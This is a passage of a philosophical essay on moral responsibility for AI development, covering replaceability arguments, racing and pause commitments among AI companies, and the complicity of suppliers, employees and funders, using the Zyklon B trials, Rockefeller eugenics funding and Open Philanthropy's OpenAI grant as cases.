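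MacAskill asks which career does more good for others and doesn't try to settle what people are permitted to do. In Sophie's case, replaceability only cancels the harm, while the good comes from her donations. His argument gives much less support to an engineer who keeps her salary and works exactly as her replacement would have.

His example of Oskar Schindler shows the difference. Schindler ran factories that supplied the Nazi army, but he used the profits to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. We admire him for doing these things, which his replacement would not have done. A man who ran the same factories well and kept the money could also have said that someone else would have run them anyway.

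### Whether someone else really would

Employers have an interest in telling staff that they are replaceable. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) warns Cambridge students about this. He argues that, logically, telling a mathematician that others will do the work if she refuses amounts to telling her that she will do it if all the others refuse, which nobody would believe. The equivalence may not hold, because statements about what *would* happen can't always be turned around this way. But he is right that the employer is assuming somebody will do the job, whatever anyone decides. Often the most the employer can honestly say is that someone else might do it.

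Chiodo gives several reasons why, if one technologist refuses to build something, someone else might not build it, or not soon. Few people have advanced mathematical training, and technical work is difficult to hand over, especially when nobody from the old team stays to explain it. A replacement may take months to find and may do the work less well. The delay can matter as much as a permanent refusal, because a flaw in someone's software may be useful to an attacker for only a few weeks, and a new government may cancel a surveillance programme before anyone finishes it.

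How replaceable a researcher is also depends on how the company hires. Suppose a developer has fifty research posts and a thousand good applicants. If one of the chosen fifty refuses, the fifty-first choice takes the post and is probably almost as good. But if the developer hires every applicant who passes a very difficult test, everyone good enough already has an offer, so a refusal leaves it with one researcher fewer. Even when the number of posts is fixed, the replacement may come from a rival developer, which then has one researcher fewer.

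AI may be making some engineers easier to replace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. An engineer who refuses to write code may therefore delay such a company less than she would have a few years ago. This applies less to someone who decides what the code is for or whether a model is safe to release.

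Refusals can also change what companies do. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had made them choose it. According to Amodei, once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a reason to flatter his own company, but if he is even partly right, an AI researcher who turns down a job and explains why can influence the company even if somebody else takes the job.

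### How much a small difference can be worth

Someone who is almost entirely replaceable can still make a large expected difference if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose that a research job at an AI developer adds one in ten million to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive, which amounts to 800 expected deaths. Suppose also that if a candidate refuses the job, there is an 80% chance that the developer will hire someone who adds exactly as much risk. Refusing then removes only a fifth of the added risk, but this still averts 160 expected deaths.

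These numbers are invented, so it is more useful to see how the answer depends on them. The number of expected deaths that a refusal averts is

N × r × (1 − qk),

where N is the number of people who would die, r is the risk the job adds, q is the chance that someone else fills it, and k is the risk the replacement would add, as a multiple of r. In the table, N is always eight billion.

| Risk the job adds (r) | Chance someone fills it (q) | Replacement's relative risk (k) | Expected deaths averted by refusing |
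|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 80% | 1 | 160 |
| 1 in 1 million | 80% | 1 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 80% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 1 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 80% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 80% | 1.5 | −160 |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 1.5 | 200 |

The answer is proportional to r, and nobody knows r to within a factor of a thousand. An estimate of r should measure how much the total risk from AI would fall if this one job went undone. Dividing the total equally among everyone who works on AI would be a mistake, because that is the share-of-the-total view Parfit attacked.

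Refusing the job increases expected deaths when the replacement is careless enough and likely enough to be hired. If the job has an 80% chance of going to someone who would add one and a half times as much risk, refusing it leads to 160 more expected deaths. This is George's situation. In the last row, the replacement is just as careless, but refusing is again the safer choice because the developer has only an even chance of finding one. People who think they are unusually careful should be suspicious of their estimate that a replacement would be more careless, because it conveniently favours taking the job and the other applicants may think the same about themselves.

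The formula leaves out the good the work might do and whatever else the person would do with her time. It also counts a one in fifty million chance of killing everyone as 160 deaths, and some people doubt that such tiny probabilities deserve so much weight. Still, anyone who accepts ordinary expected-value reasoning can't conclude that doing the work makes no difference just because someone else would probably do it, since a small remaining difference can matter a great deal when the stakes are this high.

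### When a company makes the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The excuse is hard to apply to Hinton because he kept working on neural networks for years when most researchers had given up on them. But others were working on them too, so the technology would probably still have arrived without him, only later.

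AI companies usually make the stronger claim that the others who would build it are worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says that Anthropic has looked for a middle way by trying to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to join what he calls a "race to the top" on safety. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that when many organisations can build powerful AI, a great deal depends on how they build it.

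If Anthropic is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead, its position resembles George's. But George would fill a post that somebody was going to fill anyway, whereas a new AI company adds another competitor and may make the others hurry. Suppose that without the careful company, the leading developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful company would have a 6% chance if it led, and it has an even chance of leading if it enters the race. Its entry then lowers the overall risk to 8%. But if its rival hurries in response, and this raises the rival's own risk to 14%, the overall risk is back at 10%. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, which he thinks encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also thinks a company could set a good example from second place.

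Anthropic once pledged to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #160* that Anthropic had gone back on its promises.

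One argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful company continued, that company might take the lead and nobody would be safer. But the change also meant that Anthropic's rivals could no longer expect it to stop on its own, which gave each of them a better reason to say that refusing would achieve nothing.

### A race in which every excuse is true

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, show how these excuses can support one another. Each can either race or slow down. If both slow down, they have time to understand their systems, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. If either races, the chance is 10%.

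| | Birch races | Birch slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Alder races | 10% | 10% |
| Alder slows down | 10% | 2% |

While both companies race, Alder and Birch can each correctly say that if it alone slowed down, no one would be safer. But each company's defence is true only because the other is racing. If both slowed down, neither could use it. With ten companies, reducing the risk would be harder still, since one that kept racing would be enough to keep it at 10%.

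If each company would prefer to slow down as long as the other does, only a lack of trust keeps them racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable promises with some way to check them may be enough to solve it. But if the gains from winning are so large that each would race even if the other slowed down, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do worse than if they had cooperated. Someone then has to enforce any agreement, because each company would gain by breaking it. In that case, companies that say they are building the system because someone else would are also giving a false account of their reasons, since they would build it even if nobody else were going to.

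It is therefore useful to ask any company that uses this defence what it would do if its competitors stopped. The company can answer publicly with a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down if certain others do.

### Promises to slow down if others do

Anthropic gave a partial answer in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said the developers would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic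 had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. A company with selfish motives can still make a useful promise if others can check that it is kept. But Anthropic's conditions were vague, and it had not named the companies whose agreement would be enough.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

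The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that developers disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

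Nobody who signed the statement promised to do anything if others did, so it was not a conditional commitment. It is good evidence that many people in the industry see the race as a coordination problem. But the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who help create the pressure they described. A junior engineer can reasonably treat that pressure as something she has to live with, but Amodei and Pachocki are in a much better position to offer each other terms.

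In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his proposal. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, to check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted only the plan for evaluators on its own, as the other steps depended on other companies and governments.

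Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to accept such evaluators, while Elon Musk thought companies might withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and should not be trusted to set its pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

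By early December, the companies had made more progress on evaluators than on pace. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz writes that an accord signed at the White House in September called for embedded evaluators and allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. He reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it is letting in at least some form of them. He doubts that any company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was still advising the companies on how to avoid this.

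Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the company delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, it paused the general release of new frontier models and barred the use of any new model that advances the frontier to help build later ones for 14 days, except in safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

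That is a real sacrifice, and it shows that a company can slow down somewhat without waiting for everyone else. It is less clear whether others will follow. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, but Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. OpenAI has also released a new one, GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the companies had promised to stop releasing models, but each release gives the other companies another reason to say they can't slow down alone.

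Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined it. This is the right question because only the fear of authoritarian states depends on what others would do. If Amodei would keep building even if everyone else agreed to stop, Anthropic's defence would have to rest on the claim that building powerful AI is a good idea, rather than the claim that someone else would have built it.

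## Complicity of suppliers, employees and funders

In the fraud example, the investor, the deployer and the engineers who built the model can all point out that somebody else committed the fraud. To blame any of them for their part in it, we have to show that they were complicit. Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that another person commits.

A getaway driver who plans a bank robbery with the rest of the gang is more than complicit, because he is one of the robbers. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) call people like him co-principals and hold each of them fully responsible for the outcome. At the other extreme, someone who pardons a wrong long after it happened may have contributed nothing to it. Suppliers, employees and funders usually fall between these cases, and philosophers disagree about what makes them complicit.

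### Taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on joint projects. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains his account with a picnic. One friend buys the wine and the other buys the cheese so that they can have a picnic together, and afterwards each can say "we did it". Each has what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do their part in something a group does. His Complicity Principle holds that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for it, whatever difference their own part made.

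Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, applied this idea to crime. Suppose an accomplice gives a burglar a spare set of tools that the burglar never needs. The spare tools make no difference to the burglary, but the accomplice still seems to share the guilt for it. Kutz was mainly interested in the government lawyers who wrote memos defending the abusive interrogation of prisoners after the September 11th attacks. Many of the interrogations would probably have happened without the memos, and some may have happened before the lawyers wrote them, but Kutz thought the lawyers were complicit anyway. John Gardner disagreed with the principle. He thought that accomplices must make a difference, and that on a closer look they do. His view is plausible when the burglar uses the accomplice's tools, but harder to believe when the tools are unused spares.

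Under the principle, employees can be complicit in harms they object to. In one of Kutz's examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit even if he dislikes the mines, because he keeps doing his part in the company's work. In another example, a pacifist called Miriam does research in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department is paying for and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she can't sincerely believe otherwise.

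Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on Miriam's psychology, since some people deceive themselves comfortably. She would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she works for. This is better because it doesn't excuse people for being good at not thinking about what they do.

### Weighing the contribution

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require that the helper's act did contribute to the wrong, or at least could have. But the helper doesn't have to join the wrongdoer or want the same thing. It is enough to contribute while knowing about the wrong, or when one could and should have known. A summary called *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes their measure of blame as

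(R × B × C) + (R × S).

B is how bad the wrong was. C is the size of the helper's contribution, which depends on factors like how essential it was, how close it was to the harm, whether the helper could undo it, and whether the helper planned the wrong or went along with it. S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. R is the helper's responsibility for the contribution, which is zero if the helper acted under complete compulsion or couldn't have known what was happening. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but she isn't to blame because R is zero.

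Oddly, the formula gives a shared purpose the same weight however bad the wrong is, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. This doesn't matter in the fraud example, because only the user wanted the teacher's money. The table applies the formula to the other people involved, using invented scores from 0 to 1. B is 0.5 throughout because emptying someone's savings account is serious but far from the worst of crimes.

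| Helper | R | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor who only provided money | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Investor who pressed the developer to skip safety tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Engineer who made the model's writing sound more natural | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Deployer with ordinary safeguards | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Deployer that ignored a month of complaints about the user | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |

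Someone else could reasonably choose different numbers, but it would be hard to find any that made the two investors equally blameworthy. With these numbers, the investor who interfered with the tests is also about as blameworthy as the ordinary deployer, despite being further from the fraud. Blame in this example depends more on what people did and knew than on their place in the chain.

The scores measure blame before we consider what good the contribution did. Lepora and Goodin are particularly interested in aid agencies that have to supply a warlord to reach starving civilians. They think an agency may be right to do this but should admit that it is contributing to a wrong. If supplying the warlord is right, I think the agency is justified and doesn't deserve blame, though it still owes his victims an explanation.

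Kutz's principle doesn't make any of the helpers complicit in the fraud, because none of them had a joint project with the user. But it can make employees accountable for what their company does. Suppose the developer wrongly releases a model after its safety team has warned against it, and the engineer knows about the warning but keeps working on the release. Kutz would hold her accountable for the release even if she made no difference to it. Lepora and Goodin would count her contribution as small.

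Both seem partly right. Having no effect on the result doesn't excuse someone who knowingly joins in a wrong. But if everyone who joins in is accountable, we still need to distinguish the engineer from the director who overruled the safety team, and Kutz's principle provides no way to do so.

### The men who supplied Zyklon B

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that supplied gas for killing vermin. *The Zyklon B Case*, a report of the trial, says the firm had the exclusive agency for Zyklon B in Germany east of the Elbe. The gas was mostly prussic acid and was ordinarily used to kill lice, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. The defendants were Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm; Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, who ran it while Tesch was travelling, up to 200 days a year; and Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist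 who was the senior gassing technician.

Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material that also had legitimate uses wasn't a war crime, even if Tesch knew something about the killings. This is close to the neutral-tool argument, and the court didn't accept it. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch and Stabenow had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for.

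Several of the firm's former employees gave evidence about what Tesch knew. A bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, said that in 1942 he had found a business trip report in the firm's files in which Tesch recorded that army leaders wanted to kill Jews with prussic acid, and that Tesch had offered to train SS men to do it. Sehm said he had made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer, Anna Uenzelmann, said Tesch had told her the gas was being used on human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied their accounts.

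The prosecution had no such evidence against Weinbacher. It argued that he must have known whatever Tesch knew, because he ran the business in Tesch's absence and could read all its files. The judge advocate asked the court to consider how closely Weinbacher would have watched sales of the gas, given that he received a commission on the firm's profits. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

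The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz, and said that if he couldn't, nothing he knew could make him guilty. The report gives no reasons for the verdict, so we can't be sure that the court acquitted him on this ground. No witness had shown that he knew about the gassing, although he testified that he had seen things in the camps that were "contrary to human dignity" and had told Tesch so.

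After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer argued for a lighter sentence on the ground that the SS would have achieved its aims without him, but this didn't save him. Ignoring Tesch's replaceability is consistent with treating Drosihn's lack of influence as decisive, because Tesch's firm arranged the deliveries, even if another supplier could have replaced it, whereas Drosihn had no part in the sales.

Kutz would be less forgiving if Drosihn did know. Drosihn would then have been inspecting delousing chambers and fumigating ships for a firm he knew was supplying murderers, and it seems fair to ask him why he stayed. But there are good reasons not to hang people for knowingly working at such a firm. As Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out, nobody was prosecuting Sehm or the stenographer who filed the travel reports, even though both admitted knowing more than anyone had proved Weinbacher knew.

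### The investors who didn't know

Two years later, an American tribunal reached a different result about the same gas when it tried directors of IG Farben, the giant German chemical company. *The IG Farben Trial* (US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, 1948) dates the judgment to 30 July. Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, the company that sold Zyklon B. The tribunal noted that five of the eleven members of Degesch's board, including its chairman, Wilhelm Mann, came from Farben.

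The Nuernberg Military Tribunal was convinced that Degesch had sold the SS large quantities of the gas and that the SS had used it for mass murder. But it found that Mann and the two other defendants on the board had neither any "persuasive influence" on how Degesch was run nor any significant knowledge of how its customers used the gas. The board rarely met, and members learned little from its reports. Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, testified that in 1943 an SS man had sworn him to secrecy on pain of death and told him about the extermination programme, and that he had kept this from the directors. The judges also refused to infer knowledge from the size of the shipments, because crowded camps with poor sanitation needed a lot of insecticide. In Hamburg, Weinbacher's lawyer had made a similar point, adding that it took much less gas to kill people than to kill insects.

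The tribunal acquitted directors on the gas charge but convicted other directors over slave labour at the factory Farben built at Auschwitz. In a separate opinion, Judge Hebert of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal recounts that the majority found Farben had taken the initiative there.

The two trials suggest that a supplier is guilty of a crime only if it knew of the crime and had some power over the supply. As a moral standard, this is too lenient on investors who don't ask questions. A board that rarely meets and reads uninformative reports will seldom learn anything incriminating or have much influence. Lepora and Goodin would ask what the directors could and should have known. In this case, even a conscientious chairman might not have been able to find out, because Peters feared the SS. Most investors face no such obstacle, and avoiding information in order to stay innocent is itself wrong.

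### Why AI work is a different case

Few people who compare AI developers to Tesch think the two cases are fully alike. Tesch was supplying a particular customer that was committing mass murder, and the court believed he had been told so. An AI company usually knows only that some small fraction of its millions of customers will commit crimes, and it can refuse to serve the ones it catches without stopping its legitimate business. Tesch's lawyers also claimed that the SS had put him under enormous pressure, while an AI company that turns down a customer usually risks only lost revenue. That makes it harder to excuse a company that keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer is using its model to persecute people, and the trial is most relevant to such cases.

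Complicity is much less relevant to the catastrophe that worries some AI researchers, in which an AI system itself kills people. Complicity requires another person who commits the wrong, and in this scenario there may not be one. A developer that recklessly built the system would be a principal wrongdoer, and comparing it to a supplier would understate its responsibility.

### How money connects a funder to harm

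Investors and donors rarely build anything, but people blame them for making the work possible, among other things. An investor who pays for a developer's first large computers may be essential to it, whereas someone who buys shares from another shareholder gives the developer no money. The amount of money matters less than what would have happened without it, which can be very hard to know.

A funder also signals approval. When a respected investor backs a company, other investors, employees and regulators may trust it more. A small grant can therefore contribute more than the money alone would, especially if the funder has a reputation for caution.

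Someone can profit from a wrong without having contributed to it, for example by inheriting shares in a company that once used slave labour. But it seems wrong to keep the gains while the victims go uncompensated, so profiting can create a duty to repair the harm even for someone who isn't to blame. Profit can also be evidence of what someone knew, as Weinbacher's commission was.

Funders can also be complicit by failing to use their influence. A director who could have delayed a dangerous release but said nothing is far more blameworthy than a shareholder with 0.01% of the votes, who could have done very little. A funder can be blameworthy for this failure even if the original investment was reasonable, because they may learn about the danger only later.

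The best-known international standard for such cases is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They aren't a treaty and don't create legal liability, but many companies and governments say they accept them. Under the principles, a business can *cause* a harm through its own activities, *contribute to* a harm that others bring about, or be *directly linked* to a harm it didn't contribute to, because a business relationship connects that harm to its operations, products or services. "Cause" is narrower here than in the NESS test, which would count everyone in the fraud example as a cause.

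| Relationship | Example | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A deployer publishes its customers' private conversations | Stop, and repair the harm |
| Contribute to | An investor makes a developer skip safety tests, and fraudsters exploit the result | Stop contributing, help to repair the harm, and use its influence to reduce what remains |
| Directly linked | An investor owns a small stake in a developer that wrongs people without the investor's encouragement | Use its influence, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

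The UN's human rights office has said that the principles apply even to investors with small shareholdings. Investors have a reason to describe themselves as only directly linked to a harm, since a business in that position doesn't have to repair it. In 2017 a group of large banks suggested that they would rarely contribute to harm just by financing a client. John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, objected that the categories form a continuum. A bank's position on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, how much it could or should have known, and what it did to prevent it. A bank that learns about serious abuses and keeps lending without responding may therefore come to contribute to them. These considerations are much like Lepora and Goodin's, but the principles use them to determine duties rather than blame.

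### The Rockefeller Foundation in Germany

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for German science shows how a funder's responsibility can change over time. Macrakis, in *The Rockefeller Foundation and German Physics under National Socialism*, explains that the foundation began by helping German medicine recover from the First World War. In the 1920s the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin asked it for help with his research institute in Munich. The foundation's president refused because its policies didn't cover independent institutes. But a colleague suggested that American psychiatrists might train there, and the foundation eventually paid for a building. In 1929, according to Philanthropy Daily, it also began to fund the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Anthropology in Berlin.

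The Berlin institute's full name included the word "eugenics", so eugenics was a foreseeable use of the money. Eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and many favoured sterilising people they considered unfit. This was a respectable opinion at the time. Many American states had sterilisation laws, and the US Supreme Court had upheld one in 1927. This helps explain why the foundation's officers didn't see the research as wrong, but it is a weak excuse, since eugenics also had prominent critics.

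In 1933 the new Nazi government passed a compulsory sterilisation law, under which it sterilised about 400,000 people. Ernst Rüdin, who by then directed the Munich institute, helped write the official commentary on it. During the war, the Berlin institute received body parts from Auschwitz, where Josef Mengele, a former assistant of its director, was a camp doctor. People at the foundation could not have foreseen Mengele's crimes in 1929, but they could have expected eugenicists to promote sterilisation, and after 1933 they could see that this was happening.

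*What Research, to What End?* (Sachse, 2009) reports that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran these institutes, received considerable sums from the foundation until the late 1930s. The best record of the foundation's reasoning concerns a different institute. In 1930 the foundation promised $655,000 for two buildings, one for cell physiology and one for physics, and the physics building didn't yet exist when Hitler came to power. Macrakis reports that the foundation's officers, who knew Germany well, opposed continuing the project. The foundation's executive committee and lawyer decided to keep the promise, and the foundation released the money in 1935. A few months earlier, a committee had declared that the foundation ignored flags and frontiers: "We go where there is the largest opportunity of advancing human welfare."

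Political neutrality is usually good in a funder of science, and a promise is a reason to pay. But the foundation had the most influence before it paid for the building, and its own staff had warned it by then that circumstances had changed. The German army later took over the physics institute for its wartime uranium research.

The Rockefeller Foundation didn't profit from eugenics research, but it made some of the work possible, gave it the approval of a famous American institution, and kept doing so when it could have stopped. In 2021 the foundation said that it was investigating its history with eugenics, and that its present work "does not absolve us of yesterday's mistakes". The Carnegie Institution had been more specific a year earlier. Isaacs (2020), in *Statement on Eugenics Research*, traced the institution's involvement to 1902, when it began to support the biologist Charles Davenport,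 whose work led to the Eugenics Record Office in New York. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Philanthropy's Shame* says Rockefeller gave more to German genetics than Carnegie gave to eugenics, but that Carnegie shut the Eugenics Record Office in 1939, after the office had distributed a Nazi propaganda film. A funder that can close an organisation is more responsible for what it does than one that only pays part of the bills, so Carnegie may have been more responsible for the office than Rockefeller was for the German research, even though Carnegie gave less.

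### The grant that bought a seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was already worried about the risks of advanced AI. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee OpenAI's safety work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived within twenty years, and that working closely with OpenAI would help make safety research more respectable. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

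Open Philanthropy reasoned more carefully than most investors do, and its prediction about OpenAI's importance was right. But the disclosure shows how hard it would have been for the funder to judge OpenAI impartially.

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a blog post from soon after the announcement, argued that if the money wasn't very important to OpenAI, then OpenAI was mainly getting the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, argued that philanthropy has helped to launder the reputation of the whole industry. In her view, people who present building safe superintelligence as humanity's most important project encourage everyone to overlook AI companies' current harms, such as spreading false information and exploiting workers. She somewhat overstates her case by treating people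 who worry about extinction as supporters of the AI race, since one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants to shut it down, as she mentions herself. But she is right that a funder's concern about safety can make a company look safer than it is.

The grant money couldn't have helped to found OpenAI, which already existed. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one defender who had talked to Karnofsky and reread messages from 2016 thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round sooner or received more from its other backers. A critic replied that success in frontier research is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded 30 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of success from 26% to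 45%. If it could have afforded 300, another 30 would add only about one percentage point. Which case applies depends on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. Its founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, so the second case is probably closer to the truth, although backers don't always deliver what they pledge.

### Whether careful money buys influence

Investors who worry about AI often say that a company is better off with their money than with someone else's, because they will use their influence to make it safer. If this is true, it can justify an investment that speeds up dangerous work a little. Open Philanthropy planned to check this by asking whether its partnership with OpenAI had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

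The answer isn't clear. The grant's defender wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to tell what difference any board member makes. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and another director who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

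This is only one case, and the directors may have handled it badly, but it shows that a board can do much less with its formal powers when the employees and the largest investor oppose it. Farben's directors had almost half the seats at Degesch, and the tribunal still found that they had no real influence, in their case because they hardly tried to exert any. Large investors don't always get votes either. According to court documents reported in 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat.

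A funder who wants to rely on this defence should therefore say in advance what it expects to change and what it will do if nothing changes. It should also accept that influence increases its responsibility. If Open Philanthropy did shape OpenAI's early decisions, it shares responsibility for the good ones as well as the bad.

### Whether safety staff are complicit

Many people take jobs at AI companies to make the models safer. They can be complicit in the rest of the company's work only if that work is wrong, so one defense of taking such a job is that the company is right to build its models. But some safety researchers think their own employers are taking unacceptable risks, so they can't use this defense.

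A safety researcher who says "I only work on safety" sounds like Miriam in her lab. Her work is also part of a product, since customers want models that do what they are told. Researchers concerned about safety, including Christiano, helped develop the method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. Christiano has defended the research as worthwhile overall, but it clearly helped make the models easier to sell.

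Unlike Miriam, the safety researcher may be making the harm less likely. If she finds a dangerous flaw and gets the company to fix it, she has reduced the risk, and on Lepora and Goodin's account it would be strange to count this as a contribution to the wrong. Kutz's account is less favourable to her, because she still intentionally takes part in what the company does. That seems too harsh if she took the job to limit the damage and is succeeding, just as it would be harsh to call a prison doctor complicit in unjust sentences because he treats the prisoners.

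Pauer-Studer's main example shows why we should not accept this defence too easily. Konrad Morgen was an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. He could say he was upholding the law, but the institution whose rules he enforced was committing mass murder with its leaders' approval. An AI company is very different from the SS, and its safety staff are free to resign, but Morgen's case still shows that someone can do honest work against the abuses an organisation forbids while leaving its worst policies untouched.

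It therefore matters what the safety researcher is allowed to question. If her team can delay a release, and sometimes does, her description of her job is accurate. If it can only make small improvements to models that the company will release whatever she finds, she may be reducing some harms while her presence reassures customers and regulators about the larger ones. She also probably understands those risks better than most of her colleagues, so it is harder for her to plead ignorance. She can at least refuse to let the company cite her work as evidence that a release is safe when she doesn't believe it is.

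## Leaving the decision to governments

Someone who works on a dangerous technology may think it isn't her place to decide how people use it. On this view, called the division-of-labour argument, experts can find out what the technology does and tell the government, which then decides what to do with it and takes on responsibility for its use. Like the neutral-tool argument, this relies on a choice that someone else makes later. The difference is that an elected government has a right to decide how to defend its country, whereas the fraudster had no right to decide what happened to the teacher's savings.

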